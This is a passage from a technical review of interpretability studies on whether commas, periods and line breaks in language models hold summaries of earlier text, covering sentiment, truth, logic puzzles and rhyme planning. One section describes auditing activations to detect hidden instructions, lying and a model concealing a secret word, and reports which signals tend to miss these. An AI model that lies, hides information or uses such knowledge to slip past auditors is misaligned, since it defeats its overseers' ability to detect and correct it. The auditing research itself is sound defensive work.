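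Removing the whole activation at the commas did no more damage than removing only the sentiment direction, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction. This also makes it unlikely that the ablation worked mainly by disrupting how the model processes grammar, because removing the whole activation should then have done more damage. But a sentiment test can't detect other information stored at the commas, such as which actor the review is about.

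The model still classified 81 percent of the reviews correctly with every comma's activation replaced by the same average. It could attend freely, so it may have made up for the loss by attending directly to the words. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate an equal number of other tokens, such as articles or the words after the commas. The result shows that commas carry sentiment that the model uses in ordinary sentences, but not that they carry more of it than other tokens do.

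### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a similar pattern for the truth of a statement. They gave Llama 2 models two labeled examples and then a false statement, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". They ran the models again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the output shifted from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

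In the 13-billion-parameter model, patching had a large effect in three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and period, and the end of the prompt, where the model was already forming its answer.

Truth is a better test of summarizing than sentiment in one respect. The attitude at a comma could be copied from the single word "hates". Neither "Chicago" nor "Canada" is true or false by itself, so if the period holds the truth of the statement, the model must have combined information from several words.

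Patching the whole activation can't establish this, because the period might hold only the name "Toronto", which a later layer could compare with "Canada". Marks and Tegmark therefore tried to change the truth value alone. They computed the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, then added this difference to activations at the end of new false statements and subtracted it for true statements.

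A direction learned from statements about cities, including statements with "not", also worked on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so city names can't explain its effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction moved answers for false statements 85 percent of the way to those for true ones, and answers for true statements 97 percent of the way to those for false ones.

Plausibility may explain part of this effect. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without regard to truth, moved the answers by 70 and 54 percent. Among the Spanish statements, the true ones are also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the largest model. The activations at the end of the statement carry a single variable that the model uses for its answer, whether that variable represents truth or plausibility.

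The choice of probe made a large difference to the intervention. A direction found by logistic regression on the same city statements moved the answers by only 33 and 52 percent, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the period, because Marks and Tegmark also added the direction at the last word. Patching showed information about the whole statement at the period in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it did so for statements about cities but not for ones about Spanish words.

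Adding the truth direction still moved that model's answers about Spanish words by 81 and 95 percent. The effect may have come through the last word, or the addition may have put information at a position where the model doesn't normally store any.

### Zeroing punctuation in logic puzzles

*GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) reported that a version of GPT-2 Small trained on logic puzzles gathers information about facts and rules at periods. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) extended this work to two larger models.

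The puzzles come from a dataset called RuleTaker. A short one reads "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers are true, false and unknown. The models did poorly at first, so Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned them on the task. They then zeroed the activations at all periods and the question mark after one layer, to test whether punctuation was necessary. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept only those activations and zeroed all others:

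| Model | Accuracy before / after fine-tuning | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 27% / 96% | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | 44% / 93% | first and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 45% / 96% | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The GPT-2 result depends mostly on the question mark, so it supports summarizing less strongly than it first appears to. The model could apparently answer from a few punctuation marks after losing every word, but in layers 7 to 11 (its last five, counting from 0), keeping only the question mark was enough. Zeroing only the question mark in those layers ruined the model's accuracy.

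### The question mark may simply come last

The question comes after the facts and rules, so the question mark appears to be the last token of the prompt. The paper doesn't state which position the answer is read from. If the model produces its answer at the question mark, much of the GPT-2 result follows from the architecture.

After the last layer, no attention remains, so the answer depends only on the activation at the position that produces it. Keeping that activation preserves the answer and zeroing it destroys it, whatever the token is. In layers 7 to 10, the same result shows that GPT-2 has already moved all the information needed for the answer to the final position. This helps show when the model solves the puzzle, but it would presumably also happen if the prompt ended with the word "round" or a colon. Marks and Tegmark found a similar group of activations at the end of their prompts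 and treated it as the model's prediction, separate from the activations at the end of the statement.

Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with the architecture. In DeepSeek-Coder's last layer, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary. It should be both if the answer comes from a punctuation mark, and neither if it comes from another token. Perhaps the answer comes from another token and some answers are more common than others in the test. A model whose activations are all zero at the answering position gives the same answer to every puzzle, so it could often be right if that answer is a common one.

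GPT-2 also reached high accuracy when only the periods kept their activations after layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the periods to the question mark at this point. But the periods come before the question, so the causal mask prevents their activations from containing any information about it. With the question's activations gone, the model's answer can't depend on whether the question is about Harry or someone else. So either some prompts have a period after the question, or many answers are predictable without the question, or the intervention left some information in place.

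### What zeroing everything else does to the model

Keeping only the punctuation also removes the grammar and the attention sink at the first token, and leaves later heads to attend to identical, empty positions. The outcome can be unpredictable. In one of the study's tests, on layer 4 of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, but zeroing only the periods gave low accuracy, even though the question mark and all the words were still there. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark, so they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods and restored different proportions of the other tokens. Accuracy was high with one in 15 restored and fell as they restored more.

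More information about the puzzle therefore made the answers worse. If the question mark already holds what the model needs, the extra words must be interfering with how later layers read it, perhaps because the heads that normally attend to periods now receive zeros from them. Zeroing a period may then hurt performance because of the zeros themselves, not because stored content is lost. Replacing each period's activation with the average activation at periods, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas, would have largely avoided this problem.

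Zeroing the activations at the periods in layers 0 to 4 also lowered GPT-2's accuracy. Without a transplant from another text, we can't tell whether the drop came from lost facts and rules, missing sentence boundaries or a disrupted attention sink.

### Swapping one period for another

Chauhan and colleagues transplanted activations between puzzles. In one example, the first puzzle begins with "Dave is nice." and the second with "Ben is purple." They copied the activation at the first period of the second puzzle into the first puzzle, then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as though it had read the second puzzle, the period must have carried the fact. They also tried the opposite, replacing the words of the first sentence and leaving the period unchanged.

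In all three models, replacing the words worked best in early layers and then quickly lost its effect. In GPT-2, replacing the period worked best in layer 4. In DeepSeek-Coder, the share of answers that matched the second puzzle jumped from just above 20 percent to about 60 percent in layer 4, then fell back to 20 percent. The effect of replacing the words dropped at about the same layer. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the models move the first sentence's content to its period in the first few layers. In Gemma 2, replacing the period made almost no difference.

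The lower level of 20 percent probably represents no effect. Some answers match the second puzzle by coincidence, and after the last layer, changing the activation at an early period can't affect the answer. The same reasoning undermines another finding in the paper. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at "nice" in a rule such as "All blue things are nice", about 40 percent or more of the answers matched the replacement in every layer, and they conclude that the models keep processing this word throughout. But in GPT-2 the measurement includes the last layer, where the replacement can't have any effect, so 40 percent must be the rate of coincidental matches there.

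The jump in DeepSeek-Coder is therefore about 40 points above this level, a substantial effect, though part of it may still come from disruption. Some of the questions tested whether the model had lost a fact from the original puzzle, and the expected answer to these could be "unknown". A patch that merely disrupted the model might produce that answer without transferring anything. A stricter test would include both "Is Ben purple?" and "Is Ben green?" after the same transplant and score only the questions about the new fact.

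In GPT-2, zeroing the periods did damage from layer 0 on, but transplanting a period worked best in layer 4. Chauhan and colleagues expected these results to match better. In the earliest layers, the periods may matter mainly as sentence boundaries. A period transplanted early can also still attend to "Dave" and "nice" in later layers, which would mix the old fact with the new one.

### Why the models differ

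Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with a shorter maximum input rely more on punctuation because they compress information earlier. Their results don't fit this well. GPT-2 has the shortest limit, at about 1,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-Coder, with a limit of 16,000, showed a clear effect at the first period, while Gemma 2, with a limit of 8,000, did not. Tigges and colleagues expected the opposite trend, with summaries becoming more useful as inputs get longer.

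Training is another possible explanation. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, but trained only small additions to the weights of the other two models. Every fact and rule in the puzzles ends with a period, so GPT-2 may have learned to use periods for this task. Before fine-tuning, the models answered too poorly for a useful comparison.

These studies all used models from 2024 or earlier, and the largest effects come from the older or smaller ones. The closest more recent evidence is Gao and Gao's patching experiment, which examined label words rather than punctuation.

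### One variable or the content of a sentence

The weak claim about summarizing has good support in a few cases. Commas in Pythia-2.8B hold a clause's sentiment, and the model uses it there, both in template stories and in natural reviews. In Llama 2 13B, the last word of a statement and the period after it both hold something close to whether the statement is true. The main gap is that none of these experiments shows that a comma contributes more than the word next to it. They are therefore better evidence that punctuation carries this kind of information than that it is a special place for it.

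These studies hardly test the strong claim that the period holds the gist of a passage. The stories about parties differ from each other in only one binary variable, as do the statements about cities, so even a perfect transplant could transfer only one bit. The fact about Ben is richer because it links a person to a property, but a yes-or-no question about one such fact still tests for far less than the gist of a passage.

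With more varied stories, the same kind of transplant could test for much more information. Suppose each story names one of eight people, one of eight activities and one of two attitudes, all chosen independently and with equal probability. A complete record of the clause would take 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits. A researcher could transplant only the comma's activations and ask the model who the person was, what the activity was and how the person felt about it. If only the answer about the attitude changed to match the source story, the model would be using the comma for 1 of the 7 bits.

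## Studies that apply several methods to the same positions

Few studies run a probe and an intervention at the same boundary token and compare the results across many models. Rhyming couplets suit this comparison because the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model writing the second line can look up that word directly or read a copy of its sound at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed and patched both positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only one of the 14 models relied on it there.

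### Probing for the coming rhyme

Ma and Rui had each model complete 1,200 first lines of rhyming couplets. For example, given "A rhyming couplet: She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the completions to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

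They compared the line break with the token after it, which has almost the same prefix, and used the layer where the line break had the largest lead. In Gemma-3, the lead grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. Choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates small leads, but a lead of 38 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

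The probe may not be detecting a plan, because few words rhyme with "fright" and an activation that only recorded "fright" would also help a probe guess "night". Ma and Rui therefore call such activations "planning-compatible" and identify an active planning site only where an intervention changes the rhyme.

### Patching the rhyme word and the line break

For the interventions, they used pairs of prompts that differed in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the finished line rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs, with 20 completions each. The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

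| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B shows where in the network the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the rhyme word works in early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at layer 33, where 63 percent of lines take the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. After the handoff, changing the activation at "fright" has little effect because attention has already copied the sound to the line break.

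The 95 percent interval for the peak is 48 to 78 percent, and the rates for individual pairs range from 40 to 90 percent. With only five pairs, the interval may be too narrow. The contrast with the other models is still clear, since none of their intervals for the line break goes above 21 percent.

Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma after "fright" from the line break, so the two positions can be compared, which earlier studies of punctuation didn't do. Patching the comma had almost no effect at any layer, although the comma and the line break have nearly the same prefix. The line break in Gemma-3-27B therefore has a role that the comma doesn't. Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, but this can't explain why they differ from Gemma-3-27B, because the 12-billion-parameter Gemma also separates them and shows no effect from patching the line break.

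Steering gave the same result. Ma and Rui averaged the activations from 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme sounds, then added 1.5 times the difference between two of these averages to the activation in a new prompt. At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, this produced the intended rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it worked only at the rhyme word. If steering toward ten equally likely sounds succeeds 90 percent of the time, Fano's inequality implies that the line break can pass at least 2.5 bits to the output. That is more than the one bit in the sentiment studies, but far less than the gist of a passage would require.

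### Five heads that carry the sound

Ma and Rui studied how the sound reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They first patched the output of one attention head at a time and found no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by the attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word, which was 95 to 99 percent in the top three. Patching one, two or three of the top heads still had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed 46 percent of the rhymes.

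A stricter test changed only the rhyme word's activation, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. This changed 57 percent of the rhymes, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Attention weights were useful here for shortlisting heads because patching could then test the shortlist. The sudden jump between three heads and five may come from counting only finished rhymes, which hides smaller shifts in the model's scores.

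### When blocking the line break changes little

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of steering on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Gemma-3-12B is larger than Gemma 2 9B but didn't show a pronounced effect, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model relies on the line break.

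In Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues also blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break or to both. Blocking both made the model rhyme poorly, but blocking either alone left its rhyming largely intact. When only the rhyme word was blocked, the line break must still have been able to attend to it, or the sound would have been lost.

The line break seems dispensable by this test, but patching shows that it usually controls the rhyme. The results differ because the line break and the rhyme word carry redundant information. The model can get the sound from the rhyme word if the line break is unavailable, but it usually follows the line break when both are available and disagree.

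The two routes can be close together. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads each attend to both the rhyme word and the line break while the model writes the second line. In four examples, replacing these heads' outputs with the ones they produce under steering recovered 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the next word.

The content at the line break also seems to depend on what the model still has to write. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It also responds at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to write. If the feature were only a passive trace of the preceding word, it should respond at both line breaks. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond specifically at the line break, which fits that model's insensitivity to steering there.

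The line break mostly specifies a sound, not a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered toward a particular word, "night" or "light", that word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These studies follow up on a 2025 finding by Anthropic. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the carrot line that was later used to test natural language autoencoders. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed these features and injected one for "green", at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

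Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B therefore both use the line break, though the features in Claude stand for whole words. The Anthropic researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar and colleagues point out that the Anthropic researchers also didn't analyze the activations at the rhyme word. Injecting a feature for "green" there may fail because the model stores a sound at that position rather than a planned word, so the experiment can't rule out a second route.

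A plan should also influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found little such influence in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, these models attend back to the end of the first and retrieve the rhyme. Steering the rhyme features there produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time in the two largest models. But the words the models wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

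Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in that word. Every model's answers matched the original rhyme more often than chance. The two results are compatible, because the rest of a line can make its original rhyme more likely even if the model can't rebuild the line around a new one.

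### Content that a small model doesn't use

In Gemma 2 2B, the line break holds information about the rhyme word that has no detectable effect on the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Replacing the line break's activations at every layer with those from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two poems' activations differed noticeably, with a cosine similarity of 0.925, and the replacement made the fourth line begin with the other poem's rhyme word slightly more often.

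Another experiment by Jacopin shows how easily steering at a line break can give misleading results. The prompt ended at the line break, so the model also had to predict the next word from that position. Injecting a feature for "around" made 703 of 720 lines begin with that word. The number of lines ending in a matching rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some of these only repeated "around". Excluding lines in which the word had appeared before the end, the count was 20 without steering and 4 with it.

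Random features also had their largest effects at the last position of a prompt, though these effects were much weaker. A strong effect there may therefore show only that the position determines the next token. Ma and Rui's patching experiments avoid this problem because their prompts include the first few words of the second line.

### Removing a property that a probe can read

Researchers knew well before the work on rhymes that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the last-layer activations of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. If a probe has the weight matrix W, removing its directions means projecting each activation a onto the space where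 Wa = 0. They repeated the training and removal until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing many directions can do damage whatever they contain, so the study also removed the same number of random ones. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
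|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe predicted whether a word started a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model. Part of speech was only somewhat easier to decode, but removing it harmed the model far more than removing random directions did. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage from removal, although six are too few to rule out a correlation.

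The result for syntactic roles means little, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and removing random directions was almost as harmful. The result for phrases is also limited, because BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which made the task easy. When a mask hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5 percent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

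*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) later tested this kind of removal on classifiers known not to use the property being removed. Their accuracy fell anyway, so a researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that they used it.

Removing the direction for a property the model doesn't use can still hurt its predictions if that property is correlated with one it does use. Suppose most texts in which Maria sold the boat are sad and most in which she bought it are happy. A probe for sadness will then partly read the direction for "sold", and removing the probe's direction will make "sale" harder to predict even if the model ignores sadness. The method can also miss properties the model does use, because it removes only what a linear probe can read.

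### Choosing which positions to verbalize

A verbalizer writes about 130 tokens for each activation, so describing every position of a long text takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements that take less compute can identify the positions worth describing. They verbalized 4.7 million positions from four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another model then judged whether each description was about the threat an auditor was looking for, such as an instruction hidden in the input, a lie or a secret word.

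The study compared these judgments with thirteen signals that need only one run of the model:

- four from the next-token prediction, including its entropy
- four from attention, including how much of it goes to the first few tokens
- five from the activations, including their length and how much they change from one position to the next

The study scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a relevant position above an irrelevant one, counting a reliably reversed ranking as equally good. Guessing gives 0.5. A signal from the activations was the strongest in 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and a signal from attention was the strongest in the other three. The highest score was only 0.80, and the median was 0.58.

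Some signals reversed direction depending on the threat. For example, entropy at relevant positions tended to be low when the threat was a hidden instruction and high when the model was concealing a word. Researchers therefore can't treat high entropy, or any other single signal, as a general sign that a position is informative.

A classifier given only each token's place in the conversation beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. Its features, such as whether the token belonged to the user's message, the reply or the chat template, can be computed without running the model. Part of its advantage comes from the datasets, which put the threat in roughly the same part of every conversation. The classifier also learned from labeled examples how to combine several features, while each signal had only its direction fitted.

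Auditing with this classifier required reading far fewer positions. On three of the four datasets, reading only the 5 percent of positions that it ranked highest found a relevant description in at least 95.8 percent as many transcripts as reading every position did. On the fourth, which tests for lies, the figure was 81.3 percent. On one of the first three, choosing positions at random worked just as well, because most positions gave relevant descriptions.

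The signals' top choices were often useless. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant descriptions were rare, the strongest signal's top-ranked position never had a relevant description. Many of these positions had activations with a few enormous entries, as attention sinks do. A large or unusual activation therefore isn't evidence of a summary.

Torrielli and colleagues measure relevance to an audit question, not the total information at a position. If an auditor is looking for hidden instructions, a comma that held a complete record of Maria's sale would count as irrelevant, but one that held a single bit indicating whether the text contains such an instruction could count as relevant. The judge also checked only what a description was about, not whether it was true.

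In one dataset, the judge marked 68 to 86 percent of positions as relevant, partly because the prompt told the model to protect an access code, and descriptions of that ordinary task counted as relevant even when nobody was attacking the model. In three of the four datasets, the best pair of signals ranked the template tokens just before the reply above the input for most or all models. This ranking doesn't show that those tokens held more information than the input.

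### Why the verdicts differ

Most of the disagreements about boundary tokens have one of four causes.

Probes can rank positions that have the same exact mutual information because a probe can extract only some of the information present. A linear probe is better at recovering the rhyme from the line break than from the next word, though an unlimited decoder would do equally well at both. This difference in decoding ability also helps explain why trained decoders recovered text from punctuation positions when an untrained model produced nonsense.

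The results also depend on which variable is tested. The line break in Gemma-3-27B controls the sound of the rhyme much more reliably than the exact word, so a test for particular words would underestimate its influence. The first probes for line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar problem.

Redundancy makes ablation look weaker than patching. It may also explain why a model still classified most film reviews correctly without the original activations at the commas.

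In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, most of the gap between probing and patching comes from content the models don't use. "Don't use" may be slightly too strong, since the line break could have a small influence that the rhyme word always outweighs. Measuring the logit difference between the two rhymes would detect this influence.

The table compares the methods on these terms:

| Method | Question it answers | Unit | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Verdict on a boundary token |
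|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mutual information | Does the activation determine the earlier text? | Bits | Differences too small for any practical reader | None in exact arithmetic | Holds exactly as much about an earlier clause as the next word does |
| Estimates from samples | How strongly do text and activation depend on each other at a given resolution? | Bits or nats; none for kernel scores | Bins so fine that noise looks informative | A weak signal among thousands of dimensions | Unsettled, because peaks move between punctuation and words with the kernel width |
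| Vectors trained to hold text | How much could one vector hold? | Tokens or bits | Vectors that no text would produce | A search that stops too early | None, because ordinary boundary tokens have no such training |
| Probes | Can a chosen reader find a chosen property? | Accuracy or usable bits | A correlated cue | The wrong property, or a form the probe can't read | In the largest models, the line break reveals the coming rhyme better than the next word does |
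| Reconstruction and verbalizers | What text can a language model recover? | Loss in bits, or share of correct claims | Fluent guessing | Details that barely affect the training objective | Punctuation gives back more of the prefix than nouns do, but without a baseline for guessing |
| Attention flow | Where did the content come from? | Share of attention or of the update | Attention sinks | Content that arrives through another position | Some heads at the line break read almost only the rhyme word; an early period can be a sink |
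| Context truncation | How much does the activation depend on distant text? | Cosine similarity | A token that becomes a sink when the text is shorter | A small change that matters to later layers | Punctuation changes more than most words do |
| Ablation | Does the output need this activation? | Drop in logit difference or accuracy | Damage to grammar or to a sink | Another position supplies the same content | Averaging all commas cost 17 percent of the logit difference in film reviews |
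| Removing one property | Does the output depend on this property here? | Drop in logit difference or accuracy | Correlated properties disappear too | A nonlinear trace remains | Removing sentiment at commas cost 18 percent of the logit difference in film reviews |
| Activation patching | Does the content here control the output? | Share of outputs changed, or logit difference | A learned direction that opens a new route | Content that both texts share, or a copy that outweighs the patch | The line break controls the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B and in none of the 13 other models in the same study |
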